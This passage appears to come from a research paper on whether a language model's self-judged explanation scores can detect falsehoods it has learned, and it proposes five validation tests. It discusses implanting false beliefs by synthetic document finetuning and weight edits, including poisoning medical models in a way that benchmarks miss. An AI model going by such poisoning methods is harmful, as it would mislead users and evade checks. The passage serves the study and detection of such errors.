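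If a model only recites that sea air causes scurvy, it still internally favors the vitamin C explanation, and a judge that uses this preference can reject an explanation about salt winds. If the model has absorbed the false claim, the judge has no such preference to use and will probably approve the explanation. A developer who knows only that the model keeps giving the false answer can't tell which case applies.

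Even when a model is only reciting a falsehood, judging its own answer can expose the error only if the judgment draws on the belief that survived training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this, because they did not ask their models to judge their own answers. Training a model to assert a claim might also teach it to answer "true" when asked about that claim.

Probes can't always tell the two conditions apart either. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, an ordinary truth probe classified most falsehoods as true even when they were only in the system prompt, and the model often abandoned those falsehoods under pressure. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods implanted with synthetic documents. It missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.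 But the implanted falsehoods may have been recognisable for a reason other than disbelief, such as the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents, so detecting them doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them.

Someone can also change a model's weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1 per cent of a model's weights injected false biomedical facts, a result tested on 1,025 such facts. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a standard benchmark would not reveal the change. It is uncertain whether a self-check would. The weight-editing method that Slocum and colleagues tried often implanted one aspect of a claim without a coherent belief around it, and the result did not withstand scrutiny. If the same is true of the medical edits, those falsehoods are closer to recited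 ones, and a judge would have a better chance of catching them.

### Confident errors that are not learned falsehoods

A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly, so high certainty in an error does not show that the model has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all of six attempts. They then put a short preamble in front of each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked at the questions that the model now got wrong.

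They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were above the threshold, so a system that abstained below it would still have given users these wrong answers.

The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions when the preamble was changed. For the assistant version of Mistral 7B on the TriviaQA questions, 36 per cent of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one preamble did so with both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was 8 per cent.

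These errors resemble learned falsehoods because they are confident and recur, but the model can answer correctly when the preamble is absent. A judge that received the question without the preamble might therefore reject them, although Simhi and colleagues did not test this. They deliberately excluded the errors that the objection is mainly about, in which a model is certain of a wrong answer that it takes to be true. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) examines errors closer to these. It defines a delusion as a false answer in which the model has abnormally strong belief, and describes delusions as persisting despite counterevidence.

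A falsehood in the prompt can also produce a confident error. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages for questions from two collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Three models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times, with and without a passage. On questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage, the measured uncertainty stayed low or fell, even though the passage contradicted the model's usual answer. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, was steadier.

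There are two reasons for caution about this result. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages supplied, so a model that gave the false answer was following its instructions, and its low uncertainty may have been about what the passage said. The measure is also unusual. For each token of the answer, it takes the K largest logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and computes

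uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

where aₖ is the k-th largest logit. With two logits of 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2 / 40, or 0.05. If every logit rises by 20, these two become 40 and 38 and the uncertainty halves to 0.025. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they have not changed at all. A drop in this measure therefore need not mean that the model has become more likely to give the same answer again.

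When a model judges its own explanations, a developer can remove a falsehood that came from the prompt. For example, if a retrieved web page says that sea air causes scurvy, the developer can run the judge in a new session without the page, where it can use what the model learned in training. A new session does not remove a falsehood learned in training, because the judge has the same weights.

Models also usually hold a prompted falsehood less firmly than a learned one. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false claim and used the one that worked best. The models applied the claims in practical tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the original Qwen3-8B's prompt, then told the model twice that the fact was wrong. In only 0.6 per cent of conversations, the model both asserted the fact from the start and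 still held to it after the two corrections.

Training can change this. Sutradhar and Roger trained the same model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, each document preceded by its fact in the marked field. When they then put a new false fact in that field, the model held to it in 47 per cent of conversations. Its internal states showed hardly any falsity words (an average count of 0.013), much as when it read a true fact. So training that rewards it can lead a model to treat even a claim in its prompt somewhat like something it has learned.

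### What can be inferred about the self-entailment score

None of these studies computes a self-entailment score or stable-explanations confidence for an implanted falsehood. Zhou and colleagues measured P(True) but reported it only for questions without added passages. Any conclusion about the score is therefore an inference from other tests.

The evidence shows that a language model can learn a plausible falsehood so thoroughly that it misses the error when asked to find it. Steps 2 and 3 of the objection are probably right for such falsehoods, but step 3 failed for the inverse cube law, which is much less plausible.

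We can't infer the self-entailment score's false acceptance rate from these results, because the critique test is worded differently from the entailment prompt, and the wording seems to matter. The score is also a probability, which can carry information that a verdict leaves out. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to explanations based on ordinary training and 0.75 to explanations based on an implanted claim. It approves both, so a test that records only the verdict would count the second as a complete failure, even though a developer with an answer key could use the difference between the scores.

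The experiments also can't show how often ordinary models have learned falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents that all presented the same false claim as true. In ordinary training data, a popular misconception often appears alongside texts that correct it, and the model may learn both the misconception and the correction.

Indirect evidence suggests that what ordinary models represent as true is a fairly good guide on average. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways of filtering model-written claims before training the models further on the claims that remained. One filter kept claims that a reference document supported, and the other kept claims that a probe of the model's internal states classified as true. When Mistral 7B then wrote biographies of new people, 69.5 per cent of its claims were correct with the first filter and 76.6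 per cent with the second. The probe had learned from examples labelled with reference documents, so this wasn't pure self-verification. Still, the second filter would hardly have done so well if much of what the model represented as true about these people had been false.

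## Tests that separate calibrated uncertainty from self-consistency

A confidence score can achieve a good average AUROC just by tracking how often a model's samples agree, because many wrong answers vary from sample to sample. The average doesn't show whether the score also detects errors that the model repeats every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these repeated errors *self-consistent*. In its results, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports them, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. AUROC over all errors is a weighted average of the two if both are computed against the same set of correct answers.

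| Share of errors that are self-consistent | AUROC over all errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |

If a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy would score 0.80, about what Becker and Soatto reported for self-consistency, even though it does slightly worse than chance on that fifth. On hard questions, errors with high agreement are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that the majority answer was wrong on 48 per cent of the GPQA questions where at least 80 per cent of gpt-4.1's samples agreed.

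A score that only measures agreement can't reach an AUROC above 0.5 when separating right answers from self-consistent errors. These errors have the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with them. A score that does exceed 0.5 must contain information that the samples lack.

### Test 1: questions on which every sample agrees

The first test looks for this extra information in the self-entailment score.

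1. Record the model's default answer to each question, given without random sampling.
2. Sample 15 more answers, and keep the question only if all 15 mean the same as the default answer.
3. Use an answer key to sort the remaining answers into right and wrong.
4. Have the model write explanations for each answer and judge them.
5. Within this set, compute the AUROC of the average self-entailment score and the share of wrong answers that the judge approves.

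Steps 1 and 2 follow *Too Consistent to Detect*, which resampled only the wrong answers. Here the right answers must pass the same filter, because otherwise the score could separate right answers from wrong ones by detecting disagreement among the right ones.

The test should use the self-entailment scores before division by z, because stable-explanations confidence would be close to 1 for nearly every answer in this set, right or wrong.

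A sampling temperature of 1 makes a better filter than the 0.5 used in *Too Consistent to Detect*. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples agree on the first answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the first answer's share of the samples rises to 94 per cent, and all 15 agree on it 40 per cent of the time. The lower temperature would therefore admit many questions on which the model is noticeably unsure, and the judge could do well just by repeating that uncertainty. As a further check, the self-entailment score should improve on the answer's token probability.

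If the objection is right, the judge should approve wrong answers about as often as right ones, giving an AUROC near 0.5. AUROC should be clearly higher if the defence is right that checking brings up facts that answering did not. *Too Consistent to Detect* ran the sorting steps and measured semantic entropy on the result, but adding the self-entailment score is a proposal.

Self-assessment can help on questions where the samples disagree, but those gains can't replace this test. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes CISC, which weights each sampled line of reasoning by the model's confidence in it. CISC matches or beats an ordinary majority vote with fewer samples, so the model's confidence adds useful information to the vote. But when all the samples give the same answer, that answer wins whatever the weights are.

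### How many questions test 1 needs

Only unanimous wrong answers count towards the false acceptance rate in test 1, and a dataset may contain few of them. If the judge approves a share p of n such answers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7, the margin is 16 percentage points with 30 answers and 9 with 90. With 30 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 54 per cent, where the judge would catch nearly half of these errors, to 86 per cent, where it would catch about one in seven.

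Becker and Soatto used 100 questions per dataset for GPT-4, which gave between 8 and 36 wrong answers. The table assumes that a third of wrong answers are unanimous. (That share is invented, and a pilot study would have to measure it.)

| GPT-4's error rate | Unanimous wrong answers per 100 questions | Questions needed for 30 | Questions needed for 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (physics) | 2.7 | 1,125 | 3,375 |
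| 18% (medicine) | 6 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 36% (law) | 12 | 250 | 750 |

On this assumption, the five GPT-4 datasets together would contain about 31 unanimous wrong answers. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes and was tested on 250 questions per dataset, but even its hardest dataset, law, would contain only about 45. Datasets of 100 to 250 questions are therefore too small for this test, although they can be large enough for a rough average AUROC.

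*Too Consistent to Detect* found that self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent even when its weights stay the same.

Comparing wrong answers with right ones takes still more data. Suppose the judge approves 80 per cent of unanimous right answers and 70 per cent of unanimous wrong ones. With 300 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, the margin of error on this 10-point difference is also about 10 points, so the result would barely differ from zero, if at all. A four-in-five chance of detecting the difference would require about 190 unanimous wrong answers and 1,000 unanimous right ones.

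Mistakes in the answer key also distort this test more than usual. If the key is wrong on 2 per cent of 1,500 questions, a good model may give the true answer to all 30 in every sample, and each would be scored as a unanimous error. These would make up a third of the 90 "errors" in the medicine row. The judge would be right to approve them, but the test would count each approval against it. Someone has to check the unanimous "errors" by hand before the result is reliable.

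### Test 2: implanted facts with true controls

Test 1 finds errors that a model repeats, but it can't show that the model learned them from false text. Researchers can implant a false claim through synthetic document finetuning, then compare the self-entailment scores of explanations for that claim before and after training.

A rise in the score would not be enough to support the objection, because training on any set of documents might make a model more willing to accept their subject matter. Each false claim therefore needs a matched true one of the same kind, which the model does not know yet and learns from the same number of documents. A third group, of false claims that appear in none of the documents, shows whether training made the judge more lenient in general. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

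| Explanation supports | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted false claim | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Matched true claim | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| False claim not in the documents | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The score for the implanted false claims rose by 0.55, and general leniency may account for 0.15 of that. The judge scored true claims 0.20 higher than false ones before training and 0.10 higher afterwards, so it kept half of its ability to tell them apart.

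The main statistic is the AUROC after training, counting explanations of matched true claims as right and explanations of implanted false claims as wrong. For plausible claims, the objection predicts a value near 0.5. The defence predicts a higher value, which should rise with the number of facts known to the model that conflict with the false claim. Researchers can test this by choosing some false claims with few such conflicts and others with many.

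Training changes the generator as well as the judge, so the explanations will differ too. The original model and the trained copy should each judge both sets of explanations to separate the two effects. If the original rejects an explanation that the trained copy approves, training must have changed the judge, since both were given the same text and started with the same weights.

The sample size here is the number of claims, and Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false ones. If a judge approved 70 per cent of 24 claims, the margin of error would be 18 points. Asking fifty questions about each claim would reduce that margin only a little, because a model that has absorbed a false claim will tend to get all the questions about it wrong.

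Slocum and colleagues have implanted false facts in a model and run a related test in which the model had to find the false statement in a text. The version of the implanting test that uses self-entailment scores and matched true controls is a proposal.

### Test 3: models judging each other's explanations

A model might approve its own bad explanations because it holds a false belief or because they are written in its own style. A test in which several models judge each other's explanations can distinguish these causes, provided it records which answer each explanation supports. If the cause is a false belief, the model should also approve another model's explanation for the same false answer, which it should not do if the cause is style.

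The comparison should use only questions that the judge itself got wrong, so that it can't reject other models' errors just by having the right answer. The table shows two possible results, again with invented approval rates.

| Explanation the judge reads | Result if shared beliefs matter | Result if authorship matters |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, for its own wrong answer | 80% | 80% |
| Another model's, for the same wrong answer | 78% | 50% |
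| Another model's, for a different wrong answer | 45% | 45% |

Comparing only the first and third rows would show own-error dependence in both cases. The middle row separates the two causes.

Jin and colleagues have already tested every pairing of generator and judge on short answers about medical images. Extending their regression to explanations would require another term for whether the explanation supports the answer the judge itself gave. The two statistics to report would then be the odds ratios, with their intervals, for explanations that support the judge's answer and for explanations the judge wrote.

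The same-answer ratio should be well above 1 if the objection is right, and close to 1 if judges evaluate the reasoning. There is already some evidence on the authorship ratio. Roytburg and colleagues held the wrong conclusion fixed and found that authorship made little difference for most judges. Comparing the second and third rows would be more informative.

The test will also understate how well a judge does on an ordinary mix of questions, because it leaves out those the judge can answer correctly itself. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites earlier work in which judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on such questions.

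### Test 4: explanations that should fail

A judge that evaluates explanations should give a lower score when someone damages the explanation but leaves the conclusion unchanged. The fourth test gives the judge an ordinary explanation and three controls for the same question.

| Text the judge reads | Example for scurvy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | Ships carried little fresh fruit, so sailors lacked the vitamin C they needed to build collagen. |
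| One invalid step | Ships carried plenty of fresh fruit, so sailors lacked the vitamin C they needed to build collagen. |
| Opposite answer | Salt winds damaged the sailors' gums, and the damage spread through the body. |
| True but irrelevant | Scurvy was common on long voyages in the eighteenth century. |

The versions should match in length and tone, so that the judge can't reject the controls for their style. The two statistics for each control are the average drop in score from the ordinary explanation and the share of questions on which the judge approves both versions.

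The most informative control is to insert an invalid step into explanations for both true answers and learned falsehoods. If the objection is right, the judge will still approve the explanations for learned falsehoods, because it already accepts their conclusions. If the defence is right, approval will drop by about the same amount for both kinds of answer. However, a valid explanation can start from a false premise, so a judge could catch every invalid step and still approve a valid argument from the premise that salt air destroys collagen.

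The irrelevant text tests the wording of the entailment prompt, which has the judge assess whether a text is correct given the question. A true sentence about eighteenth-century voyages is arguably correct even when the question is about something else. If the judge gives it a high score, the score measures whether the text is true rather than whether it explains the answer.

Some explanations fit an answer and its opposite equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025) developed a way to measure this in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*. In their example, GPT-4 has to explain why a hotel review is genuine and also why it is fake, and both times it gives essentially the same reason, that the review uses a lot of positive language.

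Their measure is the change in the log-odds of an answer a when the model reads the explanation e:

C(e) = log [p(a|q, e) / p(not a|q, e)] − log [p(a|q) / p(not a|q)]

If the explanation raises the probability of "genuine" from 0.6 to 0.9, C is 2.2 − 0.4, or 1.8. If it leaves the probability unchanged, C is zero. A negative value means the explanation counts against the answer it is supposed to support. Zhao and Daumé treat values above 2 as consistent and values below zero as inconsistent.

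Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were trained to recognize fake reviews, then tested on hotel and product reviews. The share of inconsistent explanations was 61.7 per cent for Yi-1.5, 75.4 per cent for Llama-2 and 85.6 per cent for Mistral.

These shares may overstate the problem. After training, the models were about 94 per cent accurate on the hotel reviews, so their probabilities before reading an explanation were probably often extreme. If an explanation lowers the probability of "genuine" from 0.99 to 0.98, C is −0.7 and the explanation counts as inconsistent, although the model's answer has hardly changed. The models were also small and the task was narrow. The ranking of explanations also depended on the wording of the prompt. Rank correlations between pairs of wordings were mostly moderate, and the lowest interval was 0.21 to 0.33.

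Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher C. Mistral's average C on hotel reviews rose from −5.6 to −0.5, a large improvement but still below zero.

The measure would be easy to add to test 4, because Becker and Soatto's method already computes both probabilities. Explanations with C near zero should get low self-entailment scores. If they don't, the judge is giving high scores to plausible-sounding text that doesn't favour either answer. Such explanations distort stable-explanations confidence less than they would a score based on the judge alone, because they leave the answer probabilities roughly unchanged. C can't detect a falsehood the model has learned, because an explanation based on that falsehood will raise the model's probability for the false answer.

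Becker and Soatto ran part of test 4 when they compared explanations for right and wrong answers, and Jin and colleagues ran another part when they gave judges true but irrelevant coordinates. Jin and colleagues call their measure for that part exploratory, because they chose it after seeing how many replies contained no usable verdict. Researchers running a new study should choose the measure in advance. The complete set of controls, with a self-entailment score for each, is a proposal.

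### Test 5: calibration on a new subject

Becker and Soatto object to calibration error because it assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. Test 5 measures what happens when they do not. The first step is to fit a curve that converts a self-entailment score s into a probability, using labelled questions from one subject:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βs)))

Here β sets how steeply the probability rises with the score, and α raises or lowers the whole curve. The second step is to apply the unchanged curve to another subject and compute the calibration error.

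Part of that error may not come from the judge. GPT-4's odds of answering correctly were 11.5 to 1 in physics but only 1.8 to 1 in law. If the judge works equally well in both subjects, a score that corresponds to a 95 per cent chance of a correct answer in physics should correspond to about 75 per cent in law. Refitting α on a few labelled law questions would correct this, because a change in accuracy alone shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every score.

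This test should report the calibration error before and after refitting α, with β unchanged. If law answers with that score are right only 55 per cent of the time, the judge works less well on law. If the objection is correct, high scores will remain overconfident in subjects where the model has learned many falsehoods, whereas most of the error will disappear if the defence is correct. A failure could have other causes, such as longer questions, so this test provides less evidence about learned falsehoods than test 2 does. Of the five tests, it comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know before using a score on new questions.

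In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for a different score. For each token of an answer, they moved the model's final internal state five steps in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. They then trained a small classifier to predict from how this affected the model whether the answer was right. They trained the classifier on a large mixture of question collections and tested it on MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Across four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, its calibration error was on average about 55 per cent lower than the strongest earlier method's.

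So a score fitted on one set of labelled questions can transfer to others, at least when the first set is broad. Fitting on a single subject would be a harder test, and also harder than Phalod's correction to token probabilities, which was fitted separately for each model and dataset. For the self-entailment score, test 5 is a proposal.

### Why the tests need labelled errors

All five tests use errors that someone outside the model has identified or created. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealized setting, detecting hallucinations automatically is usually impossible without such errors.

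They imagine a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite but must be countable. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it, and a detector has to work without knowing which world is the actual one. The setting has these assumptions:

- The detector receives true statements one at a time. Every true statement appears eventually, and no false one ever does.
- At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to particular worlds, and whether the language model would assert them.
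- Nobody tells the detector whether its guesses are right.
- The language model is simply a fixed set of statements, with no prompts.
- The detector has unlimited computing power.

The detector receives true statements one at a time and, after each, guesses whether the model asserts anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists exactly when some method could identify the actual world from the same statements. Gold and Angluin had already shown that no method can do this for most collections of worlds.

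The difficulty arises, for example, when a model asserts every statement in an infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The model is therefore free of error only in that further world.

Suppose the detector receives statements 1, 2, 3 and onwards. At some point it must answer that the model makes no errors, or it would fail in the world where every statement is true. If it gives this answer after statement n, an adversary can repeat statement n until the answer changes. The answer must eventually change because the detector would receive the same input in world n, where the model does make errors. The adversary then presents new statements from n + 1 onwards until the detector changes back, repeats the latest one until it changes again, and continues this cycle forever. Every statement eventually appears,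 so the actual world is the one where all are true, but the detector never settles on the right answer.

(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the result with a different collection, in which world i contains the multiples of i. That example seems to be a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals i and identifies the world. The theorem itself doesn't depend on it.)

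Labelled errors remove this problem. A detector that receives every statement labelled true or false can guess that the model makes no errors until it receives a false statement that the model asserts. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection.

The theorem concerns only whether a model ever asserts a falsehood, which is narrower than its title suggests. It doesn't limit how well a judge can rank individual answers, so a self-entailment score could still have a high AUROC. Unlike the first setting, real training text also contains statements that act as labelled errors, such as "people once wrongly blamed sea air for scurvy".

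The result implies that validating a model on true examples alone, however many, cannot guarantee in general that its false claims will be exposed. Adding labelled errors removes this obstacle only in the limit, as the number of examples grows without bound, and no finite test set can prove that a model has no false beliefs. But if a test set contains enough false claims of the relevant kind, we can use it to estimate how often the judge approves them, with a margin of error.

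### The tests and their predictions

| Test | Status | Statistic | The objection predicts | The defence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unanimous answers | Run for semantic entropy; proposed for the self-entailment score | AUROC and false acceptance rate among unanimous answers | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC clearly above 0.5 |
| 2. Implanted facts | Implanting and a related critique test run; proposed for the self-entailment score | AUROC between matched true and implanted false claims | Near 0.5 for plausible claims | Above 0.5, and higher when more known facts conflict with the claim |
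| 3. Judge matrix | Run for short answers about medical images; proposed for explanations | Odds ratios for the same wrong answer and for the judge's own explanation | Same-answer ratio well above 1 | Same-answer ratio near 1 |
| 4. Damaged explanations | Run in part, for opposite answers and irrelevant facts; full set proposed | Drop in score from the ordinary explanation | Little drop when the conclusion is a learned falsehood | Similar drop whatever the conclusion |
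| 5. New subject | Run for a trained classifier; proposed for the self-entailment score | Calibration error before and after correcting for accuracy | High scores stay overconfident where learned falsehoods are common | Little error left after the correction |
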